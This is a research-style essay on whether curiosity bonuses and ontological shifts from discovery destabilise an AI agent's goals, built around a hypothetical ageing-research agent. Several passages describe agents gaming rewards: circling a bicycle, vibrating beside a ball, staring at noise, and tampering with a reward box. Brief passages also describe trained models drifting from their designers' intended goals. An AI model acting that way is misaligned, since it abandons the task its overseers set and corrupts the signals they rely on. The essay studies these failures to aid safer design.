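# Whether curiosity and scientific discovery destabilize an AI's goals

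## The two worries and the terms needed to state them

An artificial agent that makes scientific discoveries has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. It also has to revise its picture of the world based on those results. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have asked whether either activity can make the agent lose the goal that its designers gave it. This is partly an engineering question, since the answer depends on how designers reward exploration. The rest is closer to philosophy and concerns what happens to a goal when the concepts used to define it turn out to be wrong.

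An example helps keep the two parts separate. Suppose a laboratory builds an agent to slow ageing in mice. The agent picks drugs, diets and gene edits, runs the experiments on robotic equipment and reads the results. Its designers score each treatment by comparing treated old mice with untreated mice of the same age on a combination of grip strength, frailty and tissue markers. Nobody knows which treatments will work, so the designers also reward the agent for surprising results. The further a result falls from the agent's prediction, the larger the reward. After two years, the agent finds that "ageing" in mice is several unrelated processes, and that a drug that slows one doesn't affect the others.

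One worry concerns the extra reward for surprise. Suppose a dull dose-finding study of a promising drug earns 5 points for slowed ageing and 1 for surprise, while an erratic experiment on whisker growth earns 1 and 7. The agent runs the whisker experiment because its total is higher, 8 points to 6, and will keep choosing experiments like it as long as the surprises last. This can happen even if the agent makes no mistake about ageing and discovers nothing.

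The other worry comes from the finding itself. Even with no extra reward for surprise, the agent still has an instruction to slow something that, by its own best account, is not a single thing. It could target the process that kills the most mice, slow all of the processes a little, or target whichever one its designers mostly had in mind. The instruction does not determine which.

### How far the example is from real systems and real biology

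*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system that uses surprise as its reward. The program takes in a dataset, proposes hypotheses and tests them by writing and running code. It asks a language model many times whether a hypothesis is true, both before the test and after showing it the result. The program measures surprise by how far the answers shift, and it counts a hypothesis as surprising only if the model's belief crosses 50 percent. A search procedure then concentrates more of the 500 hypotheses it can test near those that proved surprising. Across 21 datasets, the program found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than rival search methods, and two-thirds of its surprising discoveries also surprised human experts. But surprise is the system's only reward, so there is no separate task for it to displace. The program also works only with data, not with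 live mice.

Most current agents built on language models may not be curious even in this sense. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that such agents vary how they sample from a fixed model but do not choose actions for what they expect to learn. They claim only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in cases where the relevant computation might happen inside the network. If they are right, the worry about extra reward applies to systems whose designers add it, and not to much of what is called "exploration".

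The biology has some basis in current research. *The Danaid Theory of Aging* reports major disagreements among researchers over what ageing is, and important arguments against treating it as a single biological phenomenon. A mouse study, *Deep phenotyping and lifetime trajectories reveal limited effects of longevity regulators*, faced a practical version of this problem. A treatment that makes old mice look healthier may have slowed their ageing, or it may improve the same trait at every age. The researchers therefore gave each treatment both to mice of about 20 months and to young mice, which were 3 months old when measurements began. An effect that also appears in the young mice probably has little to do with ageing.

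Other biologists would reject the invented finding, which favours one side of a live dispute more than the evidence justifies. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* argues that at least three diets, five single-gene mutations and eight drugs slow the pace of ageing in mice, and that the slow-ageing animals share common mechanisms. In the focus groups for *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials*, 87 percent of the experts agreed that treatments can target the biology of ageing, although one doubted that the field could agree on how to measure ageing before agreeing on what the word means.

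### Reward, policy, world model and ontology

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, observes what its environment sends back, and acts again. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed. A *reward* is a number that scores an action in a given situation. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, gives the agent's aim as the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards:

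E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s is the state at each step, a is the action, R is the reward function, and E is the average over everything that might happen. Because the sum covers every step, a good policy can accept a poor experiment now to get better ones later.

The mouse agent's points for slowed ageing are its *task reward*, which scores the job the designers want done. Its points for surprise are an *exploration bonus*, which designers add to the task reward so that the agent will try things it otherwise wouldn't. Murphy describes another kind of bonus, which is large when the agent has rarely tried an action in a given state.

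A *world model* is an agent's internal account of how its environment works. The agent uses it to predict the results of actions, such as how strong a mouse's grip will probably be at 24 months if the mouse is given a particular drug. An *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and states that the world model contains. The mouse agent's ontology includes mice, doses, tissues and, at first, a quantity called the rate of ageing.

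Most learning corrects the world model without changing the ontology. If a drug works half as well as the agent predicted, the agent only has to change a number. But if the agent discovers that there is no single rate of ageing, it has to replace that quantity with several others. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) pointed out that an agent's goal may refer to entities that such a change removes, which leaves the goal without a clear meaning. He called this an ontological crisis.

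### Terminal and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a *terminal goal*, often called a "final goal", for its own sake. It pursues an *instrumental goal* only because doing so serves another goal, so it has no reason to continue once that stops being true. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, imagines a robot in a computer game whose only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. The robot has a reason to explore, because there may be a shorter path to the pasture. If it had a complete and accurate map, it would no longer have that reason. The mouse agent differs because it keeps getting a bonus for surprises whether or not they help any mouse.

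Only a disturbance of the terminal goal counts as a problem here. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns, in order to reach its terminal goals. If the mouse agent drops a drug that has failed and switches to a diet, it is still pursuing its terminal goal, as it should.

Reward functions blur the line between instrumental and terminal goals, because a reward function is a sum and nothing in a sum marks one term as a means to another. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points to many recorded cases in which people included both kinds of goal in a reward function, with unintended consequences. The mouse agent's designers did the same when they directly rewarded surprise, which they valued as a route to treatments.

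### Three places where a goal can sit

An AI's goal can be located in at least three places, and "the goal changed" means something different for each.

**The reward used in training.** *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a search for a policy that maximizes the AI's expected reward. The reward function is part of the training set-up and may not be used after training. It also need not match what its designers care about. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes the designer, who has the preferences, from the agent, which maximizes the reward. If the AI's goal is this reward function, the goal changes when somebody rewrites the function, for instance by adding a bonus.

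The mouse agent's score combines grip strength, frailty and tissue markers. After a scientific finding, the laboratory may still be able to compute this score as easily as before, but the designers have less reason to trust it. Biologists have a milder form of this problem with "ageing clocks", formulas that estimate age from molecular data. Johnson and Shokhirev (2024), in *Contextualizing aging clocks and properly describing biological age*, report that most surveyed scientists think no single metric can capture ageing, and warn against mistaking a clock's output for the ageing of the whole body.

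Designers can instead write an **explicit utility function**, a rule that assigns a value to each state in the agent's world model. The agent predicts where each plan would lead, applies the rule to the prediction and chooses the plan with the highest value. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that this can be very different from maximizing reward, using the example of a box that issues rewards. An agent that seeks high output from the box has a reason to tamper with it. If the agent instead uses the box to score the predicted outcomes of its plans, the plan to tamper is scored the same way and gets a low score.

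A goal of this kind can change in two ways. Someone, possibly the agent itself, can edit the rule, or the world model can change while the rule stays the same. If the mouse agent's rule is "the lower the rate of ageing, the better", then after the finding, "the rate of ageing" no longer refers to anything in its world model. Whether the goal has then changed is partly a matter of definition, but the agent cannot plan with it until something replaces the missing quantity.

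**The dispositions of the trained system.** A trained neural network usually contains no line of code that states its goal. It has tendencies to bring about some outcomes and avoid others, and these need not match the reward that produced them. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a search process that aims at pizza and finds a system that enjoys kneading dough. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) formalizes the point by defining a "training-compatible goal set", which contains all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour on the training data would have been optimal. Training alone does not select one member of the set. *Scheming AIs* (2023) also warns that a model trained by reinforcement learning need not have reward as its goal, and mentions curiosity as a goal that could easily diverge from reward.

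Suppose that in the mouse agent's training, the surprising experiments were nearly always the ones that slowed ageing. Then the goals "slow ageing", "raise the score" and "find surprises" would all fit its record about equally well. Suppose the agent later works in a laboratory where these goals favour different experiments, and it chases surprises. Its designers would say that its goal had changed, but it may have been disposed to seek surprises all along. Further training can also change an agent's dispositions, and the two cases may be hard to tell apart by observing the agent.

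### Outweighed, replaced, reinterpreted

To *destabilize* a terminal goal, as the word applies here, is to cause one of three things.

A goal is *outweighed* when the agent still has it, with its meaning unchanged, but something else determines what the agent does. For example, a retired teacher loves her daughter and intends to call her every evening. Most evenings she instead plays a quiz game on her phone that has prizes at unpredictable moments, though her daughter matters to her as much as ever. The mouse agent with its whisker experiments is in much the same position, at least while its task reward remains in the sum.

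When a goal is *replaced*, the agent stops pursuing it for its own sake and pursues another. Tegmark gives the example of growing up, since hardly any adult is still motivated by watching *Teletubbies*. An agent can foresee replacement and even choose it. Bostrom describes people who decide to have a child without particularly liking children, and who predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake. He distinguishes this from a change only in someone's beliefs about their goals or in how they interpret them.

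Finally, a goal can be *reinterpreted*, meaning that the agent keeps acting on the same words, but they now refer to something else. Suppose a man has always put his family first, and a DNA test shows that the father who raised him is not a blood relative and that he has two half-sisters in another city. He still puts his family first, but he now has to work out whether "family" is defined by blood or upbringing, a choice he never faced while the two coincided. The mouse agent faces a similar choice over "ageing".

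Reinterpreting a goal after a discovery can leave it unharmed or even improve it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that human values can survive a revolution in physics because people value things like tables, chairs and other people, which exist only in high-level descriptions of the world. A change in one of the three senses can also lead to a change in another. A bonus that outweighs the task during training could produce a system that pursues surprise for its own sake, in which case the task has been replaced.

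### Why the matter is disputed

Arguments for catastrophic risk from AI often assume a very capable agent with a fixed goal. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, which gives it a reason to acquire resources without limit. The argument relies on his orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It also assumes that the goal stays the same as the agent learns. Tegmark doubted that it would, and wrote of a "tension between world modeling and goal retention". If he was right, a superintelligence that keeps pursuing only the decimals of pi is less likely, but so is a dependably friendly one, because the hope of building it rests on the same assumption.

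Someone evaluating a particular agent can set that dispute aside at first and start by asking whether the reward includes an exploration bonus that could outweigh the task. If it does, the next question is whether the agent could explore well enough without the bonus. For an agent already trained with a bonus, the question is whether it is now disposed to seek discovery for its own sake. The evaluator can then ask which concepts in the goal a finding could invalidate, and what procedure, if any, would carry the goal over to a new world model. The answers make it easier to assess the general claim that capable discovery conflicts with a fixed goal, and to design tests for the agent.

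## When an exploration bonus outweighs the task

The mouse agent ran the whisker experiment because its designers had added points for surprise to points for slowed ageing. Most exploration bonuses enter the reward in the same way. At each step the agent receives

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

where the *bonus weight* β is a number, zero or larger, that the designers pick. It usually stays fixed and somebody tunes it by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), although the best balance may differ between tasks, between stages of training and even between states of one environment.

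Designers accept this arrangement because many tasks give almost no feedback. A robot arm may have to complete a long sequence of movements before it receives any reward, and an agent that tries movements at random may never complete the sequence. A bonus gives it something to learn from until then. But the learning algorithm maximizes the sum of the task reward and β × bonus. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) points out that the bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, and that if the bonus persists, training may settle on a policy that is not the best one for the task. So it matters how large β × bonus is relative to the task reward and how quickly it shrinks, which depends on what the bonus measures.

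### What the bonuses measure

The idea goes back to Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), which defined curiosity as the desire to improve a world model and added a reward for it to the external reward. The sum gave the curiosity reward no separate weight, so β was in effect 1. Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a simpler bonus, *prediction error*, which rewards the agent more the further its world model's prediction is from what happens next. He expected this bonus to run out in each part of the world as the model learned to predict it. The agent would then get "bored" and turn to parts it could not yet predict.

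A cruder method is the *visit count*, a tally n of how often the agent has tried an action in a given state. The bonus is 1/√n, which falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. An agent with a camera hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice, so designers replace the tally with a "pseudo-count", an estimate of how familiar an observation is.

*Random network distillation* uses prediction error to measure how familiar an observation is. The designers freeze one neural network with random weights and train another to reproduce its output on the observations the agent encounters. The agent receives the trained network's error as a bonus, which is small for the kinds of observation that network was trained on and large for others.

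*Information gain* requires an agent that holds several hypotheses about how the world works and gives each a probability. The bonus is the amount by which an observation shifts those probabilities. Caron and colleagues give a form that the agent can calculate before it acts:

expected gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each hypothesis's prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the mouse agent thinks a drug is equally likely to always work or never work, its average prediction is fifty-fifty, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each hypothesis predicts the result with certainty, which has an entropy of 0 bits, so the expected gain from testing the drug is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If a broken instrument prints 0 or 1 at random, every hypothesis already predicts fifty-fifty, so the expected gain from watching it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A bonus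 for prediction error would reward the agent for watching the instrument as well as for testing the drug.

Lastly, *learning progress* rewards improvement in the world model's predictions. Schmidhuber proposed it in the same 1991 paper, as a repair for prediction error.

### How large a weight is too large

In a simple example, an agent already knows how to do a task that gives 1 point for every 20 steps of work, or an average of 0.05 points per step. At every step, the agent can either work or do something else that earns only an exploration bonus. The task has become so familiar that working on it earns no bonus, an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple.

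Suppose the agent can instead visit one particular state, which gives a count bonus of β/√n on the nth visit, with β = 1. The bonus stays above the task's reward of 0.05 per step until about the 400th visit, when the agent returns to the task. By then it has collected about 39 points of bonus and given up about 20 points of task reward. In general, the switch comes at n = (β/0.05)², which is 1,600 visits for β = 2 and 4 visits for β = 0.1.

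Suppose the state is instead a source of pure noise, such as a faulty sensor, and the bonus depends on prediction error rather than a count. If the error averages 0.5, each step spent watching the sensor earns an average of 0.5β. The agent can't learn to predict the sensor, so this bonus doesn't decline with repeated readings. Working earns 0.05 per step, so watching the sensor earns more whenever β exceeds 0.1. At a β of 0.11 the agent would watch the sensor indefinitely, whereas at 0.09 it would stay on its task.

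The final case uses the count bonus again, but in a world that always has another state the agent has not visited. A first visit earns β/√1 = β, so if β exceeds 0.05, the agent always earns more by moving to a new state than by working. This happens even though the world contains no noise and the bonus for each state fades as intended, because the agent never runs out of new states.

Endless novelty is probably the most worrying case for an agent built to make discoveries. In a game with 1,000 states, a count bonus with β = 1 can keep the agent from its task for at most about 400,000 steps, but a laboratory has no such limit. The mouse agent could measure thousands of genes, in many tissues, at any age and on any diet, and each result suggests further experiments. The bonus for each state would still fade, but the agent could keep collecting bonuses by finding new states.

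Proofs that an exploration bonus fades assume that the agent can finish learning about its environment. Caron and colleagues prove that information gain goes to zero as data accumulate, and that the value of a policy under the combined reward then converges to its value under the task reward alone. They assume that one fixed rule plus random noise governs the environment, and that the agent starts out giving some weight to rules arbitrarily close to the true one. Even under these assumptions, the bonus can shrink slowly. For one common type of model, they derive a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions needed to describe states and actions, and α measures how smooth the true rule is. At this rate, with α = 1, halving the bonus takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and 4,096 times as much in ten, although an agent that chooses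 its observations well may do better.

With β below 0.05, the agent in the example never visits a new state for the bonus, so it may miss one where it would have found a much better way to do its task. A single fixed β may be unable to make the agent explore early and also let it focus on its task later, which is one reason researchers have looked for methods that shrink the bonus or keep it separate from the task.

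### When the bonus and the task agree

An exploration bonus sometimes leaves the set of best policies unchanged, however heavily it is weighted. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this for a class of bonuses in an idealized version of *TinyReproduce*, a small test in which an agent has to reproduce a dictated sequence of symbols. Each further correct symbol raises the task reward and never lowers the bonus, so an agent can't earn a larger bonus by failing the task. The proof covers a version that rewards every correct symbol, and also one with sparser rewards, provided the agent values later rewards highly enough.

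In many video games, seeking novelty can also raise the score. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents still scored higher than random play in 70 to 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on how the researchers condensed the images. In *Breakout*, players score points by knocking out bricks with a ball. Each brick removed leaves a less familiar pattern, and losing all one's lives brings back the familiar full wall, so an agent that seeks the unpredictable plays well. The researchers suggest that game designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at placing novelty along the path they want people to take.

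In other games, following curiosity did not reliably raise the score. In *Pong*, the curious agent's rallies kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximizing bounces rather than points. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *IceHockey*, the curious agent could do worse than random play. Nobody has designed a biology laboratory so that the surprising experiments are also the useful ones, so success in games is weak evidence that an exploration bonus would serve the task there.

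Burda and colleagues also ran a few games with both the task reward and the exploration bonus, using an untuned weight of 0.01 on the bonus. The effect of that weight depends on the size of the bonus, so someone inspecting an agent has to look at the product of the two. If the bonus averages 10 a step, a weight of 0.01 adds 0.1 a step, which would be twice the task reward in the example above.

### The noisy television

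Schmidhuber recognized in 1991 that a bonus for prediction error would fail in the presence of randomness. If part of the environment is inherently unpredictable, the agent will keep returning to it, because its predictions there stay wrong however long it watches. Researchers later called this the *noisy-TV problem*, after the example of a television that changes channels at random, which a curious agent should watch indefinitely.

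Burda and colleagues had not seen the effect in their games, so they built a 3D maze of nine rooms to test the thought experiment. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel.

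The television drastically slowed learning with both versions of the bonus that the researchers tested. But when they ran the experiment for long enough, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently. This would happen if the goal gave more reward per step than the television once an agent knew the way, though other explanations are possible. The result is eight years old and comes from one maze, and it is clearer evidence that the television causes a large delay than that it makes agents fail at the task permanently.

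The effect can occur without true randomness. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a class of world models, or a partial view of the environment can leave an agent equally unable to predict what happens. This makes the problem more likely in science than the television example suggests. If gut bacteria caused half the variation in a result, and the mouse agent's world model had no place for them, the result would keep surprising the agent however often it repeated the experiment. The agent would keep collecting the bonus while learning nothing, although an agent with a better model could learn a lot from the same experiment.

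### Paying for progress instead of error

Schmidhuber addressed this by rewarding the agent for changes in the reliability of its predictions. He tested the method in an artificial world of 100 states that was partly random and partly predictable. The world model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random, because the agent soon concentrated on states where its model could still improve.

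Hou, An and Du (2025) revived the idea for modern neural networks in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, calling it *learning progress monitoring*. A world model predicts the next observation, and a separate network learns to estimate how large an error the previous version of that model would have made in the same situation. The bonus is this estimated error minus the current model's actual error. On television static the two errors are equally large, so the bonus is close to zero from the start. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

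The simplest test used images of handwritten digits. One starting image always led to the same next image, and another led to a random one. The learning-progress bonus fell to about zero for both after roughly 150 training steps. A rival method, which tries to estimate the noise and subtract it, took about 400 steps and until then gave the two starting images different bonuses. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, agents with the learning-progress bonus reached an average of 1,348 across one noiseless and two noisy versions, about 95 more than agents using the next-best method.

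The results from a driving task, in which a small car moves around a valley, show the method's drawbacks more clearly. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random readings.

| Bonus | Cells visited, no noise | Cells visited, noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
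| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error on learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Without noise, four of the six rival methods explored more than learning progress did. With noise, learning progress explored the most, but it led disagreement among models by 6 points, and its own results varied by about 15 points over five runs, so that lead may be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the collapse of the prediction-error method.

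None of this helps when novelty is endless. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where most methods of this type score nothing, Hou and colleagues saw the bonus decline as the agent exhausted the part of the game it knew, then rise sharply after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new region. The bonus should behave this way in a game. But in a laboratory where there is always another learnable question, it would keep rising again, and the threshold for new states would apply to this bonus much as it does to a visit count.

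### The alarm that may never ring

So far, the bonus has at least seemed to reward learning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines whether an agent that perfectly maximizes a bonus gets the most informative experience available to it. The paper constructs a small environment where agents that perfectly maximize any of several well-known bonuses do not.

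A machine has an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes an irreversible choice to *inspect* or *play*. If it inspects, the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays dark. If it plays, it gets no report, but the display stays on and shows a digit and a colour after each button press. The button determines the digit, and the colour is random. The agent can observe the alarm either way. It knows exactly how the display works from the start, so it has nothing to learn about it. For the bonuses that depend on beliefs, the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to "never", 1/4 to the first moment at which the alarm could ring, 1/8 to the next, and so on.

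Viteri and colleagues compare the two choices by asking whether someone with the record from one policy could convincingly imitate the record from another. By this test, inspecting is strictly more informative than playing. An agent that inspected can imitate the record of one that played, because it has heard the same alarm and knows the display's rule, so it can work out the digits and toss a coin for the colours. An agent that played cannot imitate the startup report, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later, and in the worst case the agent can only guess. If an agent inspects with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2, which is zero if it always inspects and one half if it never does.

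An agent that maximizes a **count bonus** still plays if it has at least 64 steps left. Each time it sees one of the four possible observations, it earns one over the square root of the number of times it has seen that observation, including the current one. After inspecting, the agent sees the same blank observation nearly every time and collects about 200 points over 10,000 steps. If it plays and always presses the button for the digit 1, it spreads its observations over three labels and collects about 340.

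An agent rewarded for **surprise** makes the same choice. The startup report and the display's first output each carry 2 bits of surprise. After that, an agent that plays earns another bit for every random colour, for as long as it runs, although it learns nothing from them. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximizes surprise skips the inspection, whatever discount the agent applies to future rewards.

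The display also attracts an agent that maximizes **empowerment**, but for a different reason. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions influence what it will observe. The agent controls nothing while the display is dark, but when the display is on, the agent can choose the digit, which is worth one bit at each moment the display responds. Designers use this bonus because they want agents to keep their options open, and here the agent does so by giving up the only information it could not get later.

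Information gain does better, because an agent that maximizes it will inspect over any finite number of steps and under any discount. The same is true of the Brier reward, which adds up the squared changes in the agent's probabilities. The agent can learn 2 bits in total about the alarm, and it learns one of them immediately by inspecting. Inspecting loses this advantage if the agent adds up its rewards over an infinite future with no discount. An agent that plays and listens forever also gains 2 bits on average, because it hears every alarm that rings and grows steadily more confident during a long silence. Every policy then ties for best, including those that never inspect. The researchers prove that such ties cannot happen when there are only finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability.

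How a bonus measures a change of belief also matters. Two other rewards add up how far the agent's probabilities move, and both lead the agent to inspect the alarm. But suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, which differ in four yes-or-no facts. One option reveals all four facts at once, and the other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in probability, the first option's single large revision scores 1.875, while the second option's three smaller revisions score 1 each, so the agent chooses the second option and learns less. If the reward is information gain, the first option scores 4 bits and the second scores 3, so the agent chooses the first.

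Designers add an exploration bonus because they expect the agent's detours to produce knowledge that will later help with the task. With the wrong bonus, the agent can neglect the task and also skip the informative experiment. The paper shows only the second failure, because the alarm environment has no task reward.

These results describe policies that maximize each reward exactly. A learning algorithm might find different policies, since training may never reach the optimum, and an agent may have inspected the alarm during training and kept what it learned. The environment is also artificial, with an irreversible choice at the first step. Viteri and colleagues propose a score that always ranks a strictly more informative policy higher, but no general procedure can compute it. In a small planning study, a simplified version led to lower error than the Brier reward in 18 of 22 cases. Their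 earlier benchmark had shown no wins over Brier, and they do not claim that their score is better in general.

### Agents that want only information

As β grows, the task's share of the total reward shrinks towards zero, and in the limit the agent has no task. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) separates exploration methods that ignore the task reward from those that add a bonus to it. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) describes an idealized agent of the first kind, which aims to explore its world completely and needs no rewards from a teacher.

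The 2011 agent turned out to have the television problem. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent worked only in environments without randomness, and that elsewhere it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls this kind of agent entropy-seeking, because it maximizes the surprise of what it observes. An information-seeking agent instead maximizes the expected change in its beliefs about which environment it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two goals coincide in a deterministic world, because every surprise there rules out some environment the agent had considered possible.

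In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined the information-seeking version. They show that it does not mistake noise for information, avoids traps it could never leave, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Viteri and colleagues' result implies that such an agent would inspect the alarm if it had a finite lifetime and the starting beliefs they assume. The agent is a mathematical ideal that weighs an infinite set of hypotheses, so nobody can run it as specified.

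Orseau saw an advantage in knowledge-seeking as a goal. An agent that maximizes reward may find a way to tamper with its reward signal, but a knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from feeding itself made-up observations, because it already knows what it made up. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property. Such an agent also avoids the usual conflict between exploring and using what it knows, since exploring is its whole goal.

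The goal of an agent rewarded only for learning is in one respect very secure, because no other reward can outweigh it. But nobody running a mouse laboratory would choose that goal. The agent would give a mouse a drug that slowed its ageing if it expected to learn something from the result. Once it could predict the result, it would have no reason to treat another mouse.

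## Ways to explore without changing the task

Without an exploration bonus, the mouse agent may never try the drug that works best, but a large bonus may keep it running whisker experiments indefinitely. To encourage exploration with less risk to the task, designers can shrink the bonus over time, give it in a form that cancels out, restrict it when the task suffers, or use a separate policy to explore. They can also leave out the bonus and rely on the fact that information often helps with the task.

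### Shrinking the bonus on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to lower the bonus weight β until it reaches zero, after which the agent's only reward is the task reward. If enough training remains, a learning algorithm that can find the best policy for its reward will then find the best policy for the task. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues proposed a version called *policy-invariant explicit shaping*, in which the weight decreases linearly.

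The shape of the schedule affects how long the agent neglects its task. In the earlier example with endless new states, the agent neglected its task whenever β was above 0.05. If β falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 100,000 steps, it stays above 0.05 for the first 95,000. If β instead halves every 10,000 steps, it passes 0.05 after about 43,000, but halving never reaches zero, so someone has to set β to zero at the end.

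Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with random network distillation as the bonus, reducing its weight linearly from 1 to zero over the first half of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped quickly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. Over 20 runs, they ended up no better than agents that kept the full bonus, and probably worse (p = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05).

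The sign of failure to look for is a task score that falls as the bonus disappears, which suggests that the agent still needed the bonus to keep reaching the task's rewards, not just to find them the first time. A schedule would cause another problem in a laboratory. If a new class of drugs became available after β had reached zero, the agent would get no bonus for trying them until somebody noticed and raised β again.

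### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers can also keep an extra reward permanently but arrange it so that no policy gains from it. The idea was a response to well-known failures. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, which earned the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. A soccer-playing robot, rewarded for touching the ball, learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

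Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that an extra reward of the following form avoids such failures:

extra reward for moving from s to s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is a *potential*, a fixed number the designer assigns to each state. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. This method is called *potential-based shaping*.

Suppose an agent can move back and forth between states A and B, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10 and γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9 at the start of the loop because it comes one step later. The loop's discounted total is therefore 9 − 9 = 0, however often the agent repeats it.

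A plain bonus of 9 for each arrival at B would reward the agent for every lap. Each lap takes two steps, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times as much as the one before, and an endless series of laps is worth 9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 47. If the agent could leave A at any time and finish a task worth 20 points, it would do better to circle forever. With the potential-based reward, circling earns nothing and each lap delays the 20 points, so the best policy is to leave immediately.

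The same cancellation happens on any route. The discounted extra rewards over N steps are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the agent runs forever, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent's starting state fixes that number before it acts, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. As *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the theorem, every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

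If the task ends after a set number of steps, γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish, and an agent could earn extra reward by finishing in a high-potential state. Grzes fixed this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end.

The guarantee holds for any potential, but a bad potential can still slow learning by steering the agent the wrong way for a long time. Ng and colleagues suggested setting each state's potential to the task reward that the best policy would earn from there, though a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train the agent.

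### Novelty depends on history

The theorem does not directly cover most exploration bonuses. A count bonus, for example, shrinks each time the agent returns to a state, whereas a fixed Φ always gives the same bonus for the same move.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to bonuses that depend on history. The agent receives each bonus as usual, then loses them all on the last step of the episode (one complete attempt at the task). Suppose an episode has four steps, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent earns bonuses of 3, 2 and 1 on the first three. On the last step it loses 3/0.9³ + 2/0.9² + 1/0.9, or about 7.7. The loss is larger than the 6 points it received because later points count for less. The bonuses and the loss are both worth 5.61 when discounted to the start of the episode, so they cancel.

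The proof requires that the bonus at each step not depend on what the agent does later. Count bonuses, prediction error and random network distillation meet this condition. Empowerment generally doesn't, because it depends on actions the agent hasn't taken yet.

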